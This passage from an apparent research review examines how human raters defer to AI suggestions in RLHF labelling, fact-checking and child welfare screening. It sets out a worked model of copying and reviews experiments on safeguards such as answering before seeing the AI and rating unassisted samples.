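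Preference comparisons, the usual training data for RLHF, can also be influenced. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between two short drives by a simulated vehicle. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching its destination. A person could reasonably prefer the drive with more points so far, or the one with better decisions about where to go next.

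People's choices closely followed whichever of these two measures the researchers displayed, although the rules for earning points stayed the same. The researchers wanted this effect because a training method learns more accurately when people choose in the way it assumes. The size of the effect could be quite different for raters who compare chatbot answers, because they would see a model's opinion instead of a calculated score and have no fixed rules for earning points.

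## How deference enters training data and evaluations

When raters copy an AI's answers, the labels used for training and grading can become more accurate on average while hiding most of the AI's mistakes, as a short calculation shows.

### A model of copying

The model below is an original illustration, not a published result. It covers labels with two options, such as "accurate" and "inaccurate", so anyone who disagrees with a wrong AI is right. It has five quantities:

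- p is the probability that the AI is right about an item;
- q1 is the probability that a rater working alone is right when the AI is right;
- q0 is the probability that a rater working alone is right when the AI is wrong;
- d1 is the probability that a rater copies the AI's answer when it is right;
- d0 is the probability that a rater copies the AI's answer when it is wrong.

Raters who do not copy answer as they would have done alone. This gives:

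accuracy with help = p[d1 + (1 − d1)q1] + (1 − p)(1 − d0)q0

The first part covers the items the AI gets right. A rater can label these correctly by copying the AI (d1) or by judging correctly without copying ((1 − d1)q1). The second part covers the items the AI gets wrong. Copying always produces a wrong label for these, so the rater must judge correctly without copying. Copying is deference only when the rater's own answer would have been different.

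Suppose an AI labels 900 of 1,000 items correctly (p = 0.9). Raters working alone correctly label 80 percent of those 900 and 60 percent of the other 100, which makes 720 + 60 = 780 correct labels. If they copy the AI half the time, whether it is right or wrong (d1 = d0 = 0.5), and otherwise judge for themselves, they correctly label 810 of the 900 and 30 of the 100, or 840 in total.

| Measure | Raters alone | Raters copying half the time |
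|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, one rater per item | 78% | 84% |
| AI errors caught, one rater per item | 60% | 30% |
| Agreement with the AI, one rater per item | 76% | 88% |
| Correct labels, majority of five raters | 92% | 91% |
| AI errors caught, majority of five raters | 68% | 16% |
| Wrong majority labels that repeat an AI error | 38% | 92% |

With one rater per item, the AI's help improves label accuracy by six percentage points. Agreement also rises, which could be mistaken for evidence that the AI is good, although the AI has not changed. When five raters vote on each item, the accuracy gain disappears. Voting corrects mistakes only if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. On the items the AI gets wrong, copying lowers each rater's chance of being right from 60 to 30 percent, so voting makes those labels less accurate. In this example, voting stops helping on those items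 once raters copy more than one in six of the AI's wrong answers. With a very large number of raters, unaided votes would be right about almost everything, while the votes of raters who copied half the time would reproduce the AI's answers.

The figures for voting assume that the five raters make mistakes, and decide whether to copy the AI, independently of one another. If, on each item, the raters either all copied the AI or all ignored it, the vote would catch 34 percent of the AI's errors instead of 16 percent. Unaided raters also tend to get the same difficult items wrong. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, individual raters were right 75 percent of the time and a majority vote was right 81 percent of the time. If raters had erred independently and with equal probability on every sentence, five votes would have raised accuracy to about 90 percent. A real vote would therefore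 probably catch fewer than 68 percent of the AI's errors even without copying.

### How selectively raters copy

When d1 and d0 are equal, raters copy the AI's right and wrong answers at the same rate, and their accuracy is a weighted average of the AI's accuracy and their own. In the example, half of 90 percent plus half of 78 percent is 84 percent. Such indiscriminate copying can raise raters' accuracy toward that of a better AI, but they can exceed it only if they copy its wrong answers less often than its right ones. If they copied 90 percent of its right answers and 20 percent of its wrong ones, their labels would be 93 percent accurate and they would catch 48 percent of its errors. They would also agree with the AI 93 percent of the time, more often than the indiscriminate raters did, so a high agreement rate is not enough to tell whether raters copy indiscriminately.

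Researchers cannot observe copying directly, but they can estimate it by comparing raters with and without help. If a1 and a0 are the accuracy of assisted raters when the AI is right and wrong, rearranging the formula gives:

d1 = (a1 − q1) ÷ (1 − q1)

d0 = 1 − a0 ÷ q0

On the sentences where the fact-checking AI was least confident, unaided raters were right 71.3 percent of the time when the AI was right and 61.5 percent when it was wrong. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right 86 percent and about 45 percent of the time, respectively. From these figures, d1 is about 0.51 and d0 is about 0.27. Raters were about twice as likely to copy a right answer as a wrong one, so they used some judgment. The d0 estimate is rougher, and would be 0.31 if based on the study's regression coefficient.

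For raters who saw only search results and evidence, the same calculation gives 0.28 for d1 and −0.04 for d0, which is impossible because d0 is a probability. In the model, raters use help only by copying an answer, so it cannot represent help that improves a rater's own judgment, as good evidence apparently did.

With d1 at 0.51 and d0 at 0.27, the labels in the worked example would be 86 percent accurate with one rater per item and 93 percent with five, up from 78 and 92 percent without help. But the five-rater vote would catch only 38 percent of the AI's errors, down from 68 percent without help. These values of d1 and d0 come from sentences on which the AI was unsure, and raters may copy it more when it sounds certain. Still, they suggest that assisted labels could be more accurate on average, even after voting, and much worse at catching the AI's errors.

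### Comparing two AI systems

In the vaccine experiment, GPT-4 scored much higher against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Such labels are even less suitable for comparing GPT-4 with other systems. Suppose the AI in the worked example has a rival that is also right 90 percent of the time but makes unrelated mistakes. The original AI would score 88 percent and the rival 83 against the majority labels of five unaided raters, because the original's mistakes fall on items that people also find hard. The original would score 98 percent and the rival still 83 against the labels of raters who copied the original half the time. A developer would see a 15-point gap between two equally accurate systems, and might keep using the one whose answers the raters had seen.

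### From labels to a reward model

Training adjusts a reward model's scores until they predict which answers raters chose. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters choose the better of two answers 80 percent of the time, a reward model trained on their choices will score it about 1.4 points above the other. If they are careless and choose it only 60 percent of the time, the gap shrinks to about 0.4, but the better answer still scores higher. If they copy a mistaken AI and choose the better answer only 30 percent of the time, the worse answer scores about 0.8 points higher.

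Random mistakes therefore weaken what the reward model learns, but a developer can compensate by collecting more labels. More labels do not help with a mistake that raters share, because they only make the estimate of the wrong preference more precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about stress that raters may experience at work. They point out that a shift in one direction survives averaging even if raters judge independently, and that when judgments are also correlated, a dataset contains fewer independent opinions than its size suggests. They have not tested their hypothesis about stress. Showing every rater the same AI verdict could plausibly both shift their judgments in one direction and make those judgments correlated.

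The damage depends on whether the AI's mistakes follow a pattern that the reward model can recognise. If the AI tends to approve of answers with invented citations, the reward model can learn to score such answers highly. If the AI's mistakes had no pattern, the reward model could not distinguish the affected answers from the rest, and assisted labels, at 84 percent correct, would be better training data than unassisted labels, at 78 percent. In practice, AI mistakes seem at least partly patterned. GPT-4 disagreed with unaided annotators far more about some vaccine themes than others, although it was not necessarily wrong about those themes.

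Mistakes by unaided raters are also partly systematic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that inconsistent raters in two datasets of human feedback leaned in a particular direction. For 18.6 percent of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's view of whether something was harmful. AI help could reduce such biases, which may justify accepting that raters will sometimes copy the AI.

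Training a language model to earn high scores can make a rare fault common. Suppose 1 in 20 of a model's answers contains an invented citation, and a reward model trained on copied labels scores these answers above sound ones. If the system writes 20 answers to each question and delivers the highest-scoring one, users will get an invented citation 64 percent of the time. Training the language model against the reward model also tends to make such answers more common, although developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review research showing that training too hard against an imperfect reward model can lower the actual quality of answers, and that similar problems occur in methods that train on preferences directly.

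The mistake could also outlast the AI that introduced it. If the developer builds the next AI assistant from the newly trained model, that assistant may also approve invented citations. Raters would then copy its judgment half the time and choose the wrong answer 70 percent of the time. Under the simple model's assumptions, this can repeat indefinitely. Enough labels from unaided raters, who are right 60 percent of the time, would correct the mistake in the first round. Real developers have other ways to notice a fault, such as user complaints, so this outcome is possible but not a forecast.

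### A pipeline with AI-assisted annotators

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a set of eight reward models from the company Skywork AI. The company collected 40 million pairs of answers from public datasets and selected 26 million for training (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025). Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors, labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, which suggests roughly 100,000 human labels. Language models and reward models did the rest of the labelling, guided by the human labels.

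These annotators had extensive AI help:

- For each pair, a language model had described the type of task, listed the qualities a good answer should have, and written a guideline for choosing between the two answers. Annotators checked and edited this material.
- Annotators could use search engines and leading chatbots. They had to search the web to check facts and have a language model run code to check that it worked. They could not rely on a language model entirely.
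- To save time, language models judged answers to many "objective" questions, such as those about facts or mathematics, as correct or incorrect in advance. Annotators still read the answers, though only "in general".

Liu and colleagues call this human annotation, and people did make the final decision. But the advance judgments resemble the AI verdicts that made raters miss more errors in the study by Jain and colleagues. About three-quarters of the pairs were objective. The guidelines also let a language model influence what counted as a good answer before the annotator had read either answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this structure makes labels more consistent but may fail to capture minority preferences.

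As part of the project, the same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help. The researchers then trained reward models on the assisted and unassisted labels and compared the models on standard tests.

| Labels added to the starting data | Average test score |
|---|---|
| None | 71.0 |
| From annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
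| From annotators who also saw the AI-written descriptions and guidelines | 72.1 |
| From annotators who followed the full procedure, with search engines and chatbots | 74.2 |

Labels made with the full procedure were clearly more useful than unaided ones, by 2.8 points. The smaller differences are less certain, because when the researchers trained a reward model on each set of pairs before adding the new labels, the scores already differed by up to 0.6 points. That is almost as much as the 0.7 points between the first two kinds of label. The experiment also cannot separate the gain due to chatbots from the gain due to ordinary web searches.

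It also doesn't settle whether annotators passed on the AI's mistakes, because Liu and colleagues published only average scores. To find out, the researchers would have to score the reward models separately on pairs that the assisting AI had misjudged. Some of the tests could even reward copied mistakes. In one, GPT-4 rated the answers and people then checked the dataset's quality. If annotators had picked up one of GPT-4's mistakes and the checkers had missed it, the reward model would have gained points for repeating it.

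In another check, the researchers relabelled pairs in several ways and measured agreement with the original annotators' labels. People without AI tools matched 81 percent of the labels on objective pairs and 76 percent on subjective ones, while a combination of language models and human curation matched 87 and 77 percent. Liu and colleagues conclude that people perform worse without AI, but the comparison is partly circular because the original annotators had also used AI tools. AI help made the most difference on objective pairs, where language models are often right but where annotators had also seen the most AI verdicts, so either better judgment or copying would produce this result.

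There is good evidence that the annotators did more than copy language models. Filtering the first batch of new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, while human annotation raised it by 2.3. After eight rounds, the version without human labels had reached about 74 points, while versions with them had reached 79 to 83. If annotators had only repeated what language models told them, their labels could not have added this much. Some of the advantage may have come from the annotators' tools, since they could search the web and many of the language models doing the automatic labelling could not.

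Any mistake in the human labels could spread widely, because the company used those labels to train a separate "gold" reward model and as examples for the language models that labelled further pairs. About 5 million pairs then went into the training data without new labels because their original labels matched the output of the gold reward model and of either the language models or another reward model. If annotators had adopted a mistake that language models commonly make, these checks could all be wrong in the same way. People who checked a sample agreed with 86 percent of the labels the filter had kept and 92 percent of those it had reversed, but Liu and colleagues do not say whether these people had AI help.

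The company also used the finished reward models to train language models. One version of Llama 3.1 averaged 40.9 on four tests of its answers, up from 33.2 before this training and compared with 34.4 when trained with the best of the older reward models. Training on AI-assisted labels therefore did not make the model worse by this measure, but language models grade these tests and may miss the same errors as the models that helped the annotators.

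### Retraining a child welfare model

Staff decisions influenced by a risk score could likewise end up in the data for the next version of the model. Allegheny County's first two versions avoided this. The first used reports from April 2010 to April 2014. Allegheny County DHS built the second on reports from April 2010 to July 2014 and followed the children until July 2016. Staff began using the tool in August 2016, so it had not influenced any of the decisions in the data.

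However, data become less suitable as they age. The county dropped public benefit records and most behavioural health variables from the tool's second version because it had changed how it recorded them since the earlier period. Newer data would solve this problem, but from August 2016 onwards they include decisions that staff made with the tool in use.

Suppose that investigating either of two kinds of report would lead to foster care for 10 of every 100 children. The tool wrongly gives one kind high scores and the other low scores. Staff follow it, and investigate 80 of every 100 high-scoring reports and 20 of every 100 low-scoring ones. If they choose at random within each group, the county will place 8 of every 100 children from the first group in foster care and 2 of every 100 from the second. A new model trained on this data would repeat the old tool's mistake if it treated reports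 closed without investigation as evidence of safety, because it would rate the first kind as four times as risky.

The second version could not have made this mistake, because the county trained it only on children it had investigated (45,801 of 82,211 records). In the example, 10 percent of the investigated children in each group enter foster care, so a model trained only on them would rank the groups equally. But staff do not choose reports at random. If they investigated the 20 most alarming low-scoring reports and found 6 of the 10 children who would enter foster care, the rate among investigated children would be 30 percent, and a new model would overestimate the risk for the whole group. Leaving out closed reports can therefore introduce a different error, whose direction depends on how well screeners choose.

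Researchers call this the selective labels problem because a human decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, explain that the usual statistical corrections work only if every kind of case has some chance of investigation. An analyst can then give extra weight to the few investigated reports that resemble the many closed ones. Under Allegheny's low-risk protocol, staff still investigated about a fifth of the children, so outcomes existed for many of them. If staff began closing every report of some kind because the score was low, the county would have no investigation outcomes to show that the score was wrong.

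AI developers create a similar gap when they send people only the items an AI is unsure about. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI was wrong about roughly 236 of the 1,918 sentences. More than half of those errors, about 125, were in sentences the AI was confident about, which raters would not see under the proposed division of work. The researchers could count these errors because trained fact-checkers had labelled every sentence. In ordinary use, the errors would go into the training data as correct labels.

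### When agreement comes from the score

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling some of these gaps with the judgment of experienced staff. Foster care is a narrow measure of danger, since some children are at risk but can be helped at home. If almost every screener would investigate a certain kind of report, that is useful information even if few of the children are later removed. Usually only one screener decides on each report, so the researchers have to infer agreement indirectly:

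1. They train a model to predict screeners' decisions from the records.
2. They select the reports for which the model is nearly certain of the decision, for example at least 95 percent sure.
3. They test how much each prediction would change if one screener's past decisions counted slightly more, and discard those that depend on one or a few people. Otherwise, the habits of a single night-shift worker could look like a consensus.
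4. For the remaining reports, they use the screeners' decision as the label for a new risk model. For all others, they use the recorded outcome.

The method developed by De-Arteaga and colleagues can supply labels even for reports that screeners consistently close, which have no investigation outcomes. In tests on child welfare data, they found that foster care records did not fully capture the risk in some reports that screeners treated as high-risk, and that their method identified these reports more precisely. They also prove that the new labels will be better on average if, where screeners agree, their decisions match the real aim at least as often as the recorded outcomes do.

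That condition requires agreement to be evidence that a decision is right. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that decision records alone cannot confirm this, since people may agree because of a shared prejudice or an office policy. The 95 percent threshold gives some protection. If screeners investigate one group of families somewhat more often than another without good reason, the method ignores the difference unless the decision is almost automatic for one of the groups.

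A risk score could create agreement among screeners in the same way as a shared prejudice. Suppose that without the tool, screeners would investigate 70 of every 100 reports of some kind. The tool then gives these reports a high score with a default to investigate, and screeners follow it in 26 of the 30 cases they would have closed. The rate rises to 96 percent, and the method would treat the decision as expert consensus. Testing the influence of individual screeners would not reveal the problem, because the agreement comes from the score they all saw and not from any single screener.

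The method might favour decisions that followed the score. The tool calculates the score from the county's records, so a screener who follows it is easy to predict from those records. Decisions that give weight to what the caller said are hard to predict, because the records do not contain the whole conversation. The decisions predicted with the most confidence could therefore include many in which the screener added nothing of their own, and a new risk model trained on them would relearn the old score as if it were expert judgment.

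The danger would have been limited at the rates recorded in Allegheny County. With the later version of the tool, staff investigated 82 percent of children under the high-risk protocol and closed the reports on about 80 percent of those under the low-risk protocol, both well below the 95 percent threshold. Some types of report within these groups may still have passed it. To tell consensus from deference in those cases, an analyst would need to know what screeners decided before the tool existed.

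## Tests of ways to keep human judgment independent

Having people record an answer before they see the machine's is one way to learn what they would have decided without it. Allegheny's screeners do something close to this when they rate risk and safety before running the tool. Researchers have tested whether answering first also changes the final decision, mostly in tasks other than labelling AI outputs.

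### Answering before the AI

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed the answers of 199 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient for three meals out of four. For the others, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

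Some participants worked without the AI, and some saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

| Help from the AI | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
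|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Designs that made people think first | 57% | 27% |

Making people think first more than tripled their accuracy on the meals the AI got wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on those meals. Thinking first did not raise overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people in these designs were right about 67 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for those who saw its suggestion immediately. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three designs and found no significant differences among them, so answering first may work no better than a 30-second delay.

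Participants found these designs more complicated, and people who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A developer who chose a labelling screen based on raters' preferences might therefore pick one that leads them to miss more errors.

Asking people to judge before seeing the AI's answers had a smaller effect on experts. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs, each for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers along with the image, and eight gave their own answers first and could then revise them. When the AI marked a finding as present, those who saw its answers from the start agreed 71 percent of the time, and those who answered first agreed 65 percent of the time. The gap came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. On critical findings, the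 rates were 67 and 65 percent.

The radiologists who answered first then made little use of the AI, changing only 70 of 10,560 answers although they had disagreed with it on well over a thousand. Their final answers were therefore close to unaided ones, and were 90 percent accurate, compared with 91 percent for the other group and 94 percent for the AI alone. They said the AI was useful for 17 percent of the images, compared with 36 percent for the other group. Answering first did not take longer, as both groups averaged just over three minutes per image.

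Doctors in a more recent trial were more willing to change their minds. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs. Doctors who answered first scored 75 percent before they saw the AI's analysis and 82 percent afterwards. Those who saw it from the start scored 85 percent, but the difference between 82 and 85 could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who answered first (p = 0.026). Some of the rise from 75 to 82 percent may have come from taking a second look at the case, a possibility the trial can't rule out because it had no group that revised its answers without the AI.

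The order of answering affected the AI's answers too. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the AI had been given them, and 3 percent of the time when it had not. Its second opinion partly repeated the doctor's. A labelling system can avoid this by having the AI answer without seeing the rater's answer.

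### Which answer to keep as the label

A labelling team that uses this procedure should keep the rater's first answer, the AI's answer and the rater's revised answer. The first answer is the right one for grading the AI, because the AI has not influenced it. The revised answer may be better for training if the AI is more accurate than the raters.

Keeping both also lets the team count deference directly, where an experiment with separate groups can only estimate it. Take the earlier example of 1,000 items with two options, where the AI is right about 900 and raters alone about 780. The raters' first answers agree with the AI's on 760 items and differ on 240. Suppose they switch on half of those:

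| First answer | Items | Switches to the AI's answer | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the AI is right | 180 | 90 | 90 mistakes corrected |
| Right, and the AI is wrong | 60 | 30 | 30 mistakes introduced |

The team can count the 120 switches without knowing who was right. To tell the good switches from the bad, it needs trusted answers only for the 240 disagreements. If it had kept only the revised answers, it would see 88 percent agreement with the AI and could not tell how much of that agreement came from copying.

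For numerical judgments, researchers use a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (revised answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of experts in pathology, measured how much weight they gave to an AI's advice. If an expert first estimates 20 percent, the AI's estimate is 40 and the expert settles on 30, the weight is 0.5. The average weight was 0.51, or about halfway to the AI's answer. The experts seemed to give the advice more weight under time pressure.

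These measures have weaknesses. Raters who know that help is coming may put less effort into their first answer. They may also stick to that answer because they have already committed to it, in which case the number of switches understates how much they would defer if they saw the AI's answer immediately. After hundreds of items, raters may also have learned what the AI tends to say, which would influence their first answers.

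The first answer should include a "not sure" option, because people largely stop using it once they see advice. In one experiment in *AI Advice Suppresses People's Willingness to Say "I Don't Know"* (2026), participants without advice withheld judgment 35 percent of the time, while those with advice did so 1 percent of the time. Paying for accuracy raised the rate among those with advice to only 7 percent. Payment also made people more likely to override the AI and improved their accuracy when they had its advice. Bonuses have been less effective in checking tasks. Beck and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and the fact-checkers at Google DeepMind still followed many wrong verdicts.

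### Training people to disagree well

Training might let people see a score and still use their own knowledge. *Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised online experiment on child maltreatment screening. Participants practised making decisions with an AI's predictions where mistakes had no consequences. The aim was "critical use", which means weighing a prediction against what the person knows from information the model lacks. With practice, novices came to disagree with the AI in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. The novices' explanations drew on the written story of each case, which was not available to the model.

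The experiment measured how closely decisions resembled those of experienced workers, not whether the decisions were right. Kawakami and colleagues chose this kind of measure because no recorded outcome matches what screeners are trying to judge. But experienced workers can share a bad habit, and training people to decide as they do would pass it on. An online exercise also lacks the pressure to agree that Allegheny's staff described. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes related work in which child welfare workers helped design training materials, but the researchers did not plan to introduce the materials for the Allegheny tool.

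A stricter test is possible for raters who check facts or code. A developer could train half of them on items with known answers, then compare how many of the AI's errors each half catches.

### When people and AI together beat the better of the two

Each of these procedures assumes that a person adds something to the AI. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined that assumption by pooling 370 results from more than 100 experiments. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent interval −0.39 to −0.07).

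Combining people with the AI produced better results than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone, presumably because people overrode too many of its correct answers.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the pattern has persisted with generative models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.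 Results also varied so much between experiments that the averages are poor predictors for any one task.

The worked example follows the same pattern. With one rater per item, AI-assisted labels are more accurate than unaided ones but less accurate than the AI's own, and they are no longer independent of the AI. A developer in this case might do better to use the AI's labels and have the raters do a separate check without AI help.

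These pooled averages are limited as evidence about oversight because, like average accuracy in the fact-checking experiments, they do not show whether people caught more of the AI's mistakes. In *AutoAnalysis*, for example, people gained more on average from AI that explained itself, but they may not have caught more of its mistakes.

### Safeguards with less direct evidence

Four other measures follow from the evidence on deference. The status in the table refers to their use in labelling work.

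| Measure | Status | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a random share of items without help | Partly tested | Less accurate labels for those items if the AI is usually right |
| Inserting known errors among the AI's suggestions | Partly tested | Rater time on items made up for the test |
| Recording what each rater saw | Proposed | Software and storage |
| Making it equally easy to accept and reject | Tested | More correct suggestions rejected |

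Unassisted ratings work well as a research method. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers who saw wrong suggestions made more wrong decisions than a control group that saw none. Without the control group, the researchers could have attributed those mistakes to hard questions. Unassisted rating has yet to be tested as a routine practice in which the same raters move between items with and without help.

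In the worked example, withholding help from a random tenth of the items would lower overall accuracy only slightly, from 84 to 83.4 percent. However, the sample has to be large, because over-reliance can be detected only on items the AI gets wrong. A sample of 100 unassisted items would include about 10 AI errors, and the estimated share of errors that raters catch would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. With 1,000 items, the margin would be about 10 points. The developer should also choose the items at random, because a sample of low-confidence items would leave out the AI's confident mistakes.

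Withholding advice on some items might change how raters treat the advice they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment designed to isolate this effect. One group received advice on all eight tasks and the other on six. The advice was always correct, so differences in its accuracy could not explain a difference between the groups. Because participants never received wrong advice, the experiment cannot show whether occasional withholding helps people catch it.

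Planting errors in the material people check tests their vigilance only for the kinds of error planted. Beck and colleagues planted several kinds of error in emissions figures that participants checked. Participants caught 82 percent of the wrong digits and similar slips, and 77 percent of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of the errors they could recognize only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. A developer who planted only typing mistakes would conclude that its raters were careful, and would learn little about the errors they were most likely to miss.

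It is less clear that planted errors make people more careful. In the same experiment, half the participants saw three wrong suggestions at the start and half saw three correct ones, and both groups caught later errors at about the same rate. Beck and colleagues suggest placing planted errors throughout a task and adapting the task to how people respond. Telling raters which errors they missed might also help. Whoever inserts the errors must remove them before training a model on the labels.

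A record of exposure would list which AI output each rater saw, which version of the model produced it, and whether it appeared before or after the rater answered. The record would not reduce deference, but without it nobody could later tell which labels the AI output might have influenced. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study Allegheny's software fault only because they had both the shown and the assessed scores. Beck and colleagues could not test whether the order of the items mattered because their software had not saved it. Even a good record will not show whether a rater consulted a chatbot in another window.

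Beck and colleagues tested equal effort directly, with mixed results. Requiring participants to correct the errors they flagged led them to accept more wrong figures but reject fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher with the extra work, at 68 percent compared with 66, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for their characteristics and time on the task. Removing the extra work therefore reduces missed errors but increases mistaken rejections, which may be worthwhile when a missed error does more harm than a needless second check. Beck and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones. A hotline could similarly balance the effort by asking staff to justify accepting a default as well as overriding it.

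### When independence is worth its price

The radiologists' results allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost or gained by answering before seeing the AI's answer. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at findings on which experts usually agree, where the reference answers are most reliable. When the AI was right, radiologists who answered first were 94 percent accurate, compared with 96 percent for those who saw its answers immediately. When the AI was wrong, those who answered first were 66 percent accurate, compared with 62 percent for the others.

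Answering first lowered accuracy by 2 points on the items the AI got right and raised it by 4 points on those it got wrong. On these figures, it improves average accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, it would add about 19 mistakes per 1,000 items and prevent 2. Answering first would then be worthwhile only if a developer considered a missed AI error nearly ten times as bad as any other mistake. The differences are small and come from 19 people, so the true ratio could be very different.

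This calculation counts only the accuracy of the final label. A team can get independent answers without giving up the AI's help by recording raters' answers both before and after they receive it. Doing this for a random sample of items is enough to grade the AI and track how often raters change their answers. The remaining items can go to raters with whatever help makes their labels most accurate.
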